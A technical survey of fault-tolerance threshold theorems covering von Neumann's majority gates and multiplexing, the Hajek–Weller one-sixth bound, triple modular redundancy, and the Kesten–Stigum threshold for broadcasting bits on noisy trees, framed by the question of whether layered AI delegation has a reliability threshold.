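# Fault-tolerance threshold theorems: reliable computation from unreliable components, and whether layered AI delegation has a threshold

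## What a reliability threshold is

A fault-tolerance threshold theorem is a mathematical result about machines whose parts sometimes make errors. It states that if each part errs rarely enough, a designer can add spare parts so that a computation of any length still gives the right result with high probability, and that above some error rate no number of spare parts is enough. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first result of this kind in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, with electrical relays and nerve cells in mind. Later researchers proved versions for broadcasting networks, for arrays of cells that repair themselves and for quantum computers. The question of whether such a threshold exists now comes up for AI systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to other agents, which then do the same.

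Suppose a computation takes n steps, each step is correct with probability 1−ε, errors are independent, and nothing checks or repairs them. Then all n steps are correct with probability (1−ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this probability is about 99% for 10 steps, 37% for 1,000 steps, and 0.005% for 10,000 steps. Cutting ε tenfold only allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Reliable computations of unlimited length on parts of fixed quality therefore require removing errors while the computation is still running.

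### Gates, circuits and what counts as a failure

Most of the theory uses a model that goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). A gate takes a few bits and outputs one bit by a fixed rule, such as the majority of its three inputs. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) defines a noisy gate as one that outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, whatever its inputs. A noisy circuit connects such gates without feedback, so signals run one way from the inputs to a single top gate, and each gate errs independently.

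A formula is a circuit in which every gate's output goes to exactly one place, so the wiring forms a tree. Formulas are wasteful because a designer who needs an intermediate result twice has to build two copies of all the gates that produce it. But the copies share no gates and their errors are independent, which makes formulas much easier to analyse.

A gate fails when its output differs from what a perfect gate would have produced from the same inputs (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis 1991, *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*). A gate that correctly processes a wrong bit has not failed, even though its output may be wrong. The component error rate ε therefore measures only the errors a gate introduces, not those it inherits. The model also excludes dead parts and covers only what hardware engineers call soft errors, where a part works most of the time but occasionally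 makes an error (Unger 2007, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*).

We can ignore ε above 1/2 because, as von Neumann pointed out, a gate that is wrong more than half the time computes the opposite function correctly more than half the time, so the designer can relabel it.

Redundancy, or overhead, is the number of components a protected computation uses for each component of the unprotected one. Pippenger and colleagues define it exactly for functions whose smallest perfect circuit has N gates. For each function, they take the smallest noisy circuit that computes it within the permitted error and divide that circuit's size by N. The redundancy is the largest of these ratios.

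### How an unprotected signal fades

The chance that every step is right is a harsh measure, since some errors cancel. A bit that flips twice is right again. The better measure for a single bit is its bias, which is 1 minus twice its error probability: a perfect bit has bias 1 and a coin toss has bias 0. (Unger uses "bias" for a gap between two output probabilities, which comes to the same number when a machine errs equally often in both directions.)

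Suppose a bit passes through a chain of noisy copiers, each of which flips it with probability ε, and let ρ be the probability that the bit is right at some point in the chain. It is right after the next copier if it was right and the copier worked, or if it was wrong and the copier flipped it, so the new probability is (1−ε)ρ + ε(1−ρ). Subtracting 1/2 shows that each copier multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1−2ε. Bias is twice that distance, so a bit that starts perfect has bias (1−2ε)^n after n copiers. Von Neumann derived this for a memory element that has to keep re-storing its own state. Pippenger and colleagues prove the general rule: when independent flips act on one bit, their biases multiply, even if the flips have different probabilities.

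With ε at 0.1%, the figures are as follows.

| Steps | Chance that no step errs | Bias of the relayed bit | Chance that the relayed bit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.82 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.135 | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.000000002 | 50% |

The bias halves about every 350 copiers. Von Neumann stressed that the output of a long chain eventually becomes a coin toss, unrelated to the bit that went in. A reliably wrong output, by contrast, would still be informative.

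### Voting when the counter is perfect

The obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed this method in 1785 for juries and assemblies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his result, which assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, and independently of the others. With an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of voters and tends to 1. It tends to 1 by the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes approaches p, which is above 1/2.

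Adding voters reduces the error quickly when each voter is reliable. If p = 0.9, a single voter errs 10% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when two or all three err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With eleven voters, at least six must err, and the probability of that is about 0.03%. When p is above 1/2, the error of n voters is at most (2√(p(1−p)))^n, which is 0.6^n at p = 0.9, so the error falls exponentially as n grows. Less reliable voters are needed in much larger numbers. At p = 0.6, the majority of eleven voters is wrong about a quarter of the time, and reducing the error to 2% takes around a hundred voters. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the result worse.

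### Why one vote at the end does not settle the matter

Condorcet's theorem leaves out errors in counting the votes, but in a machine the counter is another component that can fail. Suppose the eleven voters above report to a counter that, like each of them, is wrong 10% of the time. The final answer is then wrong about 10.02% of the time, slightly more often than a single voter's. Von Neumann stated the general limit: if one component delivers the final answer, the machine as a whole cannot be more reliable than that component. He got round this by carrying the answer on a bundle of many wires and taking the value on a large majority of them, "yes" or "no", as the answer.

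Even a perfect vote would not help much if it were taken only at the end, because errors arise at every step and a chain's last bit becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. Suppose many independent copying chains run side by side, with a flawless vote over their last bits. The number of chains needed grows as one over the square of each last bit's bias toward the correct value. For chains of 1,000 copiers, about 220 chains bring the error down to about 2%. For chains of 10,000 copiers, the same result takes about 10^18 chains. The number of chains needed for a single vote at the end thus grows exponentially with the length of the computation.

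Running the copies through the same gates in parallel does not avoid this. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in lecture slides on von Neumann's paper, call the effect signal attenuation. A bundle of wires that starts out mostly right drifts towards ambiguity with each gate unless a restoring step counteracts the drift. A restoring step takes several copies of a value, some of them wrong, and returns copies of which fewer are wrong. The machine has to apply restoring steps throughout, and von Neumann showed that this can work even though they have to be built from the same faulty gates as everything else.

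### Noisy channels are an easier problem

Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a sender can encode a message so that it crosses a noisy channel at a positive rate with an error probability as small as one likes. This does not solve the problem of computing with unreliable components, because his setting has noise only in the channel. As Christandl and Müller-Hermes (2020) point out in *Fault-tolerant Coding for Quantum Communication*, the proof of his formula for capacity, the highest achievable rate, assumes that the encoder and decoder work perfectly. That is realistic for ordinary electronics, since the error rates of logic gates in modern computers are effectively zero, but not for quantum hardware. Even so, *Constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum input/output and communication* (2026) still describes noise-free encoders and decoders as the conventional assumption.

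The perfect ends are worth a great deal. A channel that flips each bit with probability 40% still has positive capacity, about 0.03 bits per use, and the same is true in principle at any flip rate short of 50%. Gates get no such latitude. Evans and Schulman review proofs that three-input gates with a 40% error rate cannot compute reliably in any arrangement whatever. Christandl and Müller-Hermes give a quantum comparison. One standard noisy channel can still carry quantum information when it corrupts about 19% of what passes through it, whereas the thresholds they cite for computing under the same type of noise are around 0.1%. (Those are rates at which someone has proved that a scheme works, so the true gap may be smaller.)

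In computation, the parts that find and remove errors also make errors. Christandl and Müller-Hermes extend the channel results to this setting and again find a threshold. For any channel and any small reduction in rate, there is a gate error rate below which faulty encoders and decoders still suffice.

### What a threshold theorem guarantees

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) gives a modern statement of the theorem. If the component error rate is below a fixed threshold, a noisy circuit can do the same job as any perfect circuit of N gates with a final error of at most ε_L, a target the designer chooses. The number of gates grows only by a factor proportional to log(N/ε_L). With a target error of 1%, going from a million gates to a trillion multiplies this factor by only 1.75. The added delay is also tolerable. It depends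 on the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. According to *Information Theory and Noisy Computation*, von Neumann's reliable circuits are deeper than the perfect ones by at most a constant factor.

Theorists often settle for less than a freely chosen ε_L. Evans and Schulman call computation reliable if a single error bound below 1/2 works for every function, however large, so the bound cannot approach 1/2 as computations get longer. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains why even a fixed error of, say, 20% is enough. If the whole computation is repeated n times and the result is decided by majority vote, the error falls exponentially in n. The votes must be counted without error, but only once, at the end, and the number of repetitions needed to reach a given error does not depend on the length of the computation.

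"Threshold" can mean the error rate above which a particular design stops working, or the rate above which no possible design works. The first can never exceed the second and is often well below it, so a machine that fails above some error rate may just be badly designed.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and most of the difficulty in applying the theorems outside electronics lies in them.

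The most obvious condition of a threshold theorem is that every component must err with probability below the threshold. That probability also must not rise as the machine grows. If larger machines had worse parts, adding redundancy could cause more errors than it corrected.

Faults must also be close to independent. Von Neumann assumed full independence, but he described a weaker condition that he thought much more realistic. Faults may depend on the state of the network and on each other, provided that each component still fails with probability at most ε in any particular state. On a strict reading, the probability that every component in a given set fails still falls exponentially with the size of the set, as voting requires. The condition does not cover a single cause that strikes many components at once, which makes voting much less effective.

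Reliable computation also needs a supply of fresh parts, which is easy to overlook because the circuit model assumes it implicitly. Each gate in a circuit is a new component with its own chance of error, and Evans and Schulman allow the designer to feed the constants 0 and 1, or the original inputs, perfectly into any gate. The quantum model of Christandl and Müller-Hermes includes the supply explicitly, since preparing a new qubit (quantum bit) and discarding an old one are elementary operations, and each can be faulty. A restoring step uses up fresh parts because it has to replace many spoiled copies with cleaner ones. This need continues throughout the computation. Gács (1986) observes that information decays wherever a machine stores it, so the machine has to maintain it actively, and he concludes that reliable computation from unreliable components requires massive parallelism.

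The last assumption is that a right answer is fixed in advance. Von Neumann's problem begins with the function that the machine is to perform, without which nobody could say whether a gate had failed. Jury theorems also assume a right answer, and Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative their main metaphysical assumption. A logic gate easily meets this assumption because a table of inputs and outputs settles every case, but there may be no such table for a task that one agent describes to another in a paragraph of English.

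## Majority voting when the voting gates are also unreliable

A restoring step built from faulty gates has to remove more errors than it adds. Von Neumann worked out when this is possible for the simplest voter, which he called a majority organ. It is a gate that reads three bits and outputs the value that at least two of them share. His lectures, published by Princeton University Press in 1956, give a short formula for calculating the gate's output error rate from its input error rate.

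### What one majority gate does to the error rate

Suppose three wires should all carry the same bit, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. By the same count as for three voters, the majority is wrong with probability 3η²(1−η) + η³, or 3η²−2η³. The gate then adds its own errors. Its output is wrong if the majority was wrong and the gate worked, or if the majority was right and the gate erred. The output error is therefore

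η' = ε + (1−2ε)(3η²−2η³).

The formula is easier to read in terms of bias. Substituting b = 1−2η gives

b' = (1−2ε)(3b−b³)/2.

Any noisy copier shrinks a signal's bias by a factor of 1−2ε. The rest of the expression is the gain from voting, which multiplies a weak bias by about 1.5. A weak signal therefore grows at a majority gate only if 1.5 × (1−2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6.

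A designer can stack the gates in a tree, so that three gates feed a fourth and so on. Each layer applies the formula once more, and after enough layers the bias settles at a value that the formula leaves unchanged. One such fixed point is b = 0, a coin toss. Any other has to satisfy

b² = 3 − 2/(1−2ε),

and the right-hand side is positive only when ε is less than 1/6, or about 16.7%. At ε = 1% the equation gives b² = 0.959, so the bias settles at 0.979 and the error at about 1.03%. At ε = 10% it gives b² = 0.5 and an error of about 14.6%. At ε = 20% the right-hand side is negative, and only the coin toss remains. The table follows bits that start out wrong 40% of the time.

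| Layers of voting | Error at ε = 1% | Error at ε = 10% | Error at ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35.5% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 36.1% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 1.03% | 17.6% | 46.7% |
| No limit | 1.03% | 14.6% | 50% |

When ε is 20%, starting with a more accurate bit does not help. A bit that starts out correct is wrong 20% of the time after one layer of voting and 42% of the time after ten.

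Even below the threshold, voting can add errors if the incoming bits are already accurate. At ε = 10%, if the incoming bits are wrong 5% of the time, the gate's output is wrong 10.6% of the time. Sun (2025) plots this case in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* and finds that the gate reduces errors only if the incoming bits are wrong between about 15% and 50% of the time. The stable error always stays above ε because the last gate can itself fail. Von Neumann gives the stable error as ε + 3ε² plus smaller terms, so it is barely above ε when the gates are reliable.

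The formula is also symmetric between right and wrong bits, so if the incoming bits are wrong more than half the time, voting makes them worse as fast as it would improve bits that were mostly right. At ε = 1%, repeated voting raises an initial error rate of 60% to about 99% and keeps it there. This is unavoidable because the gate must preserve both 0s and 1s and has no information about which is correct. Von Neumann remarks that an organ that always pulled its wires towards one level would destroy information, because a system with a single stable state cannot store anything. A restoring step therefore has to act while most copies are still right.

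Von Neumann thanked the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann for discussions of the problem in 1951. A passage from *Turing's Cathedral*, quoted in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), credits the two with circuits that gradually improved a signal even though each component was right only 51% of the time. If that recollection is accurate, they cannot have used three-input majority gates, which must be right more than 83% of the time. Majority gates with more inputs tolerate more noise, and Sun shows that the error rate they can tolerate approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

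### Why gates that compute need a lower error rate

So far, all three wires were supposed to carry the same bit. A gate that computes something receives different bits, and the vote protects it much less. If the inputs to a majority gate should be 1, 1 and 0, an error in either of the first two changes the result. Von Neumann used a bound that holds in every case: the output error is at most ε + 3η. A computing gate can thus roughly triple the error, and the restoring gates have to bring it back down before the next computation.

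Von Neumann's first construction alternates computing gates with voting gates. For each gate in the perfect circuit, the designer builds three copies of everything that feeds it, takes a majority vote of the three versions of each input, and passes the results to the computing gate. If every wire entering the vote has an error of at most η, the vote changes this bound to ε + (1−2ε)(3η²−2η³), and the computing gate then triples it and adds ε. The errors stay under control if the result is no larger than the original η. Von Neumann found that this is possible only for ε below 0.73%, and at that limit the error on the wires is about 6%. To keep the wire error at 2%, the gates can err at most 0.41% of the time.

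This proved that reliable computation with faulty gates is possible, but the scheme uses an enormous number of gates. Every additional step triples the number, so a computation μ steps deep needs about 3^μ gates. Von Neumann considered a depth of 160 unremarkable for an ordinary calculation. It would require about 2 × 10^76 gates, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. Claude Shannon, who reviewed the work after von Neumann's death, called the scheme "only of logical importance" (Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*).

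The 0.73% figure depends on the details of the construction, as von Neumann pointed out, and a designer can raise it by voting several times between computing steps. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) reports that this raises it to 9.47%, which follows from the formulas above. Many layers of voting bring the error down to its stable value, and the next computing gate raises it to at most ε plus three times that value. Voting can recover from any error below 50%, and the bound reaches 50% at ε = 9.47%.

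Von Neumann's bound is also too pessimistic, because it counts all three inputs. When the inputs to a majority gate disagree, the output is right as long as the gate works and the two matching inputs are right. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, applies this to gates that output the minority value of their three inputs. With one restoring layer per computing layer, his scheme works up to an ε of about 1.6%, more than double von Neumann's figure. Noisier gates need several restoring layers per computing layer, and less noisy gates can do several computing steps before they need a restoring layer.

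### How Hajek and Weller reach one sixth

A gap remains between 9.47% and the 16.7% at which voting itself stops working. Hajek and Weller close it by changing the gate that does the computation.

Any circuit can be built from NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. When both inputs should be 1, a NAND gate gives the right answer only if both are 1, which has probability (1−η)². This probability falls below 1/2 once η exceeds 29%. As ε approaches 1/6, even fully restored wires exceed that error rate, because their stable error approaches 50%. The gate's output would then be wrong more often than right, and further voting would favor the wrong value.

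Hajek and Weller use a three-input gate, XNAND, that takes one noisy copy of the bit x and two separate noisy copies of the bit y. If the two copies of y agree, the gate outputs the NAND of x and y. If they disagree, it outputs the opposite of x when the first copy of y is 0, and it outputs 0 when the first copy is 1.

*Reliable computation from contextual correlations* gives the full truth table, which shows why this works. If all three inputs have the same bias b, the output has bias b when x and y are equal and b² when they differ. The gate's own noise then multiplies this bias by 1−2ε. The output bias is therefore positive however small b is, and layers of majority gates can build it up again. The number of layers depends on ε but not on the size of the circuit. The method works for every ε below 1/6, and Hajek and Weller also prove that no other formula of three-input gates can tolerate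 more noise.

The number of gates still grows exponentially with depth, because with L layers of voting, each XNAND gate needs 3^L copies of everything that computes x and twice as many copies of everything that computes y.

The proof also requires every gate to err with probability exactly ε, which Hajek and Weller call being "reliably unreliable". A better gate can cause trouble because XNAND relies on its inputs being equally noisy. Suppose x is 0 and y is 1, the first copy of y is perfect, and the other two inputs are each wrong 45% of the time. Even a flawless XNAND gate is then wrong about 70% of the time. If gates may err less often than ε, Hajek and Weller can show only that the limit lies between 8.4% and 16.7%. Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic, because a gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, change over time and differ from one gate to the next.

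### Multiplexing: bundles in place of single wires

All these constructions deliver the answer on one wire, so the final error cannot fall below ε. Von Neumann's multiplexing removes this limit and avoids the exponential growth in circuit size by replacing every wire in the original circuit with a bundle of N wires. The designer chooses a tolerance, such as 7%. A bundle then counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, "no" if at most 7% do, and a malfunction otherwise.

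Each gate of the original circuit becomes an executive organ followed by a restoring organ. The executive organ does the computing with N gates side by side, each of which takes one wire from every input bundle and drives one wire of the output bundle.

This step adds errors. Von Neumann gives an example with majority gates and bundles of five wires. Two input bundles each have four wires on, and the third has none on. If the wires that are off in the first two bundles are in different positions, only three of the five output wires are on, so two bundles that were 80% correct produce one that is 60% correct.

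The restoring organ reduces the share of wrong wires in a bundle. It splits each of the N wires into three, shuffles the resulting 3N wires, and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a share α of the wires was wrong, about 3α²−2α³ of them are wrong afterwards, ignoring new gate errors. This is the earlier formula for the chance that a single wire is wrong, applied here to the share of wrong wires in a bundle. The improvement is largest when about 21% of the wires are wrong, which the organ reduces to about 11.5%.

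A voting tree must start with 3^L copies to get through L layers, whereas the restoring organ takes in a bundle of N wires and outputs N wires, so it can act as often as necessary. Individual wires still err at a rate of at least ε, but the bundle fails only if many wires are wrong at once, and the probability of that falls exponentially as N grows.

### Why the wires have to be shuffled

The majority formula assumes that the three inputs to a gate err independently. After the split, the three branches of a wire always carry the same value, so a majority gate that received all three could not correct an error. The shuffle sends the branches to different gates, so that each gate votes on three different wires.

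Von Neumann was especially concerned about circuits with feedback, where a signal returns to a gate it has already passed through. He considered a NAND gate that receives its own output, so it fires at every other moment. It stores one bit, according to whether it fires at even or odd times. If the gate makes one mistake, the pattern shifts and stays shifted until the next mistake, so a single error corrupts the stored bit. A bundle of N such loops without a shuffle is N separate loops, and each loses its bit this way. Shuffling brings signals from different loops to the same gates, where they can correct each other.

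Von Neumann did not prove that a suitable shuffle exists. He thought most complicated permutations would work, and he proposed one that numbers the wires in binary and moves the last digit of each number to the front. According to Pippenger, von Neumann's estimate of the number of gates also rested on a heuristic argument, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later gave a rigorous proof.

### Von Neumann's numbers and his verdict on the cost

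For the detailed calculation, von Neumann switched from majority gates to NAND gates, which he called Sheffer organs. A layer of NAND gates inverts the signal, so the restoring organ needs a second layer to invert it back. Together with the executive organ, this makes 3N gates for every gate in the original circuit.

He found that a tolerance of 7% works best and that ε then has to be below 1.07%. Above that rate, the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundles are. This limit is specific to his design. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) proved that the exact limit for formulas of two-input NAND gates is about 8.86%. Von Neumann then set ε at 0.5%, or one error in 200 operations, and calculated the probability that a multiplexed gate malfunctions in one operation. The last column shows a recalculation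 by the editor of a 2010 edition, who found a mistake in one of the printed formulas.

| Wires per bundle | Von Neumann's figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

With a bundle of 1,000 wires, the multiplexed gate is still no more reliable than a single gate, which errs 0.5% of the time. The risk of error falls quickly as the bundle grows beyond that, and doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 wires cuts the risk by a factor of several hundred million.

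Von Neumann, for example, considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, and wanted an average of eight hours between errors. The machine performs about 1.4 × 10^13 tube operations in that time, so each operation may fail with a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This requires bundles of 14,000 wires. At three gates per wire, the computer would need about 105 million tubes instead of 2,500. Reliability then improves quickly with bundle size, and bundles 25% larger would make errors about 1,600 times rarer.

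He made a similar estimate for the human brain, assuming 10^13 basic units, each active ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This required bundles of 28,000 wires, or 23,000 after he allowed for multiplexing leaving fewer units to do the actual computing. The required size was nearly the same for a vacuum-tube computer and a brain, and he settled on about 20,000 as typical. Shannon describes the result as a redundancy of 60,000 to 1, which agrees with 20,000 wires at three gates per wire.

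Von Neumann concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the components of his day. He thought future technology might change this, and that the numbers were not unreasonable for something as small as a nerve cell. But he doubted that the brain works this way, because the scheme sticks too closely to a fixed plan taken from mathematical logic. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later recalled, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

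### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers adopted a much smaller version of the idea, called triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a unit do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. Von Neumann drew this arrangement in his lectures as the starting point for his first construction. The name was in use by 1962, when Lyons published a paper on the technique. *Interwoven redundant logic* (Pierce, 1964) cites that paper.

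The voter is the weak point because there is only one. If each of the three units is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect voter reduces the error rate to 0.03%. A voter that errs 0.1% of the time raises that to 0.13%, and most of those errors come from the voter. A voter as unreliable as the units would cancel the gain. Triple modular redundancy therefore makes sense when the units are large and complicated and the voter is simple enough to be far more reliable than they are.

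Shannon compared this difficulty to the old question "Who will watch the watchman". If the voting parts are unreliable, the machine has to take several votes and then vote on the results. In a machine with many stages, a designer can place three voters after each stage. Each voter reads all three units of that stage and feeds one unit of the next, so a faulty voter corrupts only one of the three copies, and the next vote can correct the error. No later vote can correct the voter that delivers the final answer, so that voter has to be built from better parts.

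## Passing one bit through a noisy tree or layered network

Von Neumann's majority trees combine many correct copies of a bit into one. Broadcasting works in the opposite direction, starting with one bit at the root of a tree, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The root sends a copy to each of its b children. (From here on, b is the number of branches, not a bias.) Each child passes on whatever it received to b children of its own, and so on for n levels, so the tree ends in b^n leaves. Each edge independently flips the bit with probability ε. An observer who sees only the leaves must guess the root's bit.

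Geneticists use this model for traits that mutate between ancestors and descendants, and physicists use an equivalent one for magnets. The model also resembles the way an instruction passes down through layers of AI agents.

A blind guess is right half the time. Researchers call reconstruction possible if the observer's chance of being right stays above some fixed number greater than 1/2, however deep the tree is. Depth makes each leaf less informative, since a leaf at level n has a bias of only (1−2ε)^n towards the root's value, but it also adds leaves. Reconstruction turns out to be possible exactly when

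b(1−2ε)² > 1.

Equality holds at the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where the critical error rate ε is (1−1/√b)/2. That is about 14.6% for two children per node, 21.1% for three and 34.2% for ten.

### Below the critical error rate, counting the leaves is enough

The simplest guess is the value that most leaves hold. If each leaf scores +1 when it matches the root and −1 when it does not, the expected total is b^n(1−2ε)^n, which grows by a factor of b(1−2ε) per level. If the leaves were independent, random fluctuations in the total would grow by a factor of √b per level. The expected total outgrows them if b(1−2ε) > √b, which is the condition above.

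The leaves are not in fact independent, because a flip near the root affects every leaf below it. If two leaves have their last common ancestor j levels up, the product of their scores averages (1−2ε)^(2j). Summing over all pairs of leaves gives the variance of the total. Divided by the square of the expected total, it is

(1 − (1−2ε)²) × (r⁻¹ + r⁻² + … + r⁻ⁿ), where r = b(1−2ε)².

If r is above 1, the terms in the sum shrink and the ratio levels off at (1−(1−2ε)²)/(r−1); otherwise the ratio grows without limit. The table shows how large the expected total is relative to the fluctuations in a tree with two children per node, where the critical rate is 14.6%.

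| Levels | Leaves | Expected total ÷ standard deviation, ε = 10% | Expected total ÷ standard deviation, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.89 | 0.025 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 0.88 | 0.0009 |

*Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) uses this ratio to bound how often the best guess is right. If the variance is v times the square of the expected total, the probability that the guess is right exceeds the probability that it is wrong by at least 1/(1+v). At ε = 10%, the observer is therefore right at least 72% of the time at any depth with two children per node, and at least 86% with three. The figure cannot approach 100%, however many leaves there are, because both edges below the root of a binary tree flip 1% of the time, and the leaves then look exactly as they would if the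 root had held the other value.

For irregular trees, the same proof weights each leaf by the electric current that would reach it if the tree were a network of resistors. The condition stays the same, except that b becomes the tree's branching number, a kind of average number of children per node. Evans and colleagues were surprised that a weighted count has the same threshold as the best possible method, since a count ignores the leaves' positions. They draw a small tree on which the majority value among the leaves is the wrong guess for the root. The leaf values require four flips if the root held the majority value, but only three if it held the other.

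### Above it, the information runs out

Showing that no method can infer the root's bit from the leaves requires a measure of all the information the leaves carry about it. Mutual information measures this, and is 1 bit if the leaves determine the root and 0 if they are independent of it.

Sun works through Evans and Schulman's proof that a noisy edge passes on at most a fraction (1−2ε)² of the information that reaches it. The factor is squared because a bit with a small bias β carries about 0.72β² bits of information, and the edge multiplies β by 1−2ε. Strong signals lose more than the bound requires. A perfect bit that crosses an edge with ε = 10% keeps 0.53 bits, less than the bound of 0.64.

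After n levels, one leaf therefore carries at most (1−2ε)^(2n) bits about the root. There are b^n leaves, so together they carry at most (b(1−2ε)²)^n bits, which tends to zero when b(1−2ε)² is below 1. In a binary tree with ε = 20%, this upper bound is 0.037 bits after 10 levels and 0.000002 bits after 40.

Adding up the leaves like this needs a justification, because two bits together can reveal something that neither reveals alone. For example, two fair coin tosses together determine whether they match, but neither toss alone gives any information about that. Evans and colleagues compare the tree with one in which every leaf has its own separate path from the root. They show that adding noise to the leaves of the separated tree can produce leaves with the same statistics as the real ones, so the real leaves hold no more information about the root than the separated ones. The separated leaves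 are independent once the root is fixed, so the information they hold together is at most the sum of what each holds alone.

Faithful copies of the root's bit can still reach the leaves at error rates where reconstruction fails. An edge that flips with probability ε behaves exactly like one that copies faithfully with probability 1−2ε and otherwise outputs a fresh coin toss. In a binary tree with ε = 20%, each node has on average 1.2 faithful children, so unbroken chains of faithful copies can reach any depth. But the observer cannot tell which leaves these chains end in, and there are too few of them to be detected against the random variation in the count of 0s and 1s. This happens in binary trees when ε is between 14.6% and 25%.

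That range delayed the proof for almost two decades. Evans and colleagues recount that Frank Spitzer claimed in 1975 that the information always dies out, and that Kamae's counterexample appeared in 1977. A year later, Moore and Snell pointed out that the counterexample followed from a theorem Kesten and Stigum had published in 1966 on branching processes, which are models of growing populations. In 1995, Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved the impossibility half for regular trees, including the case of exact equality. Evans and colleagues extended the result to trees of any shape.

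### More symbols and lopsided errors

The theorem is exact for a bit that flips equally often in both directions. For other channels, 1−2ε is replaced by λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix in absolute value, which measures how slowly a single line of copies loses information about its starting symbol. Mossel and Peres (2003), in *Information Flow on Trees*, show that counting how many leaves hold each symbol works if bλ² is above 1 and fails if it is below. But the arrangement of symbols among the leaves can carry additional information.

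A simple version of one of their examples uses three symbols. A node holding 0 passes on 0 half the time, and 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each. A node holding 1 always passes on 0, and a node holding 2 passes on 1 or 2 with equal probability. Whatever the root holds, any given grandchild is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. A single grandchild is therefore independent of the root, and λ is zero. But an observer who sees many grandchildren grouped by parent can work out what each parent held, and from the parents what the root held. Mossel and Peres prove that with enough children per node this works at any depth.

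Symmetric errors can cause the same gap if there are enough symbols. In the Potts model, an edge either keeps the symbol or replaces it with one of the others, all equally likely. Mossel and Peres report that with sufficiently many symbols, reconstruction is possible when bλ > 1, a much weaker requirement than bλ² > 1. With so many symbols, neighbouring leaves rarely match by accident, so a match is good evidence that both inherited the symbol.

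According to *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026), Sly showed that the Kesten–Stigum condition is exact for three symbols if nodes have enough children, and is never exact for five or more. The gap can be large for colourings, in which every child takes a random colour different from its parent's. If each node has b children, the condition allows about √b colours, but *Broadcasting colourings on trees* (2012) gives the true limit as about b/ln b. With 1,000 children per node, the two figures are roughly 33 and 145. For bits whose two values have different error rates, *The Kesten Stigum Reconstruction Bound is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* (2016) shows that the condition remains exact if the difference is small.

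Where the condition is no longer exact, it still determines whether reconstruction is robust to additional noise on the leaves. Janson and Mossel proved in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees is Determined by the Second Eigenvalue* (2004) that if bλ² is above 1, some information about the root survives any amount of this noise short of total randomness, while if bλ² is below 1, enough noise destroys it. The amount of noise needed depends on the channel. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) finds that with a very large number of symbols, the root can be recovered from noisy leaves even below the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

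The condition also limits simple methods of estimating the root from the leaves. One such method uses a low-degree polynomial, a sum of terms that each multiply a few leaf values. Counting leaves is the degree-one case. *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2021) showed that low-degree estimators fail for some channels with λ = 0, even though the root is recoverable. *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2024) extended this result to all channels with bλ² below 1, for degrees up to about the logarithm of the number of leaves. *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025) raised that degree limit exponentially.

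Belief propagation is fast and optimal on trees, even where low-degree polynomials fail. It works upwards from the leaves, calculating the probabilities for each node from those of its children. In many statistical problems, researchers take a failure of low-degree polynomials as a sign that no fast method exists, but that inference is wrong on trees. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) still treats the low-degree limit as somewhat meaningful, because it coincides with the limit for robust reconstruction.

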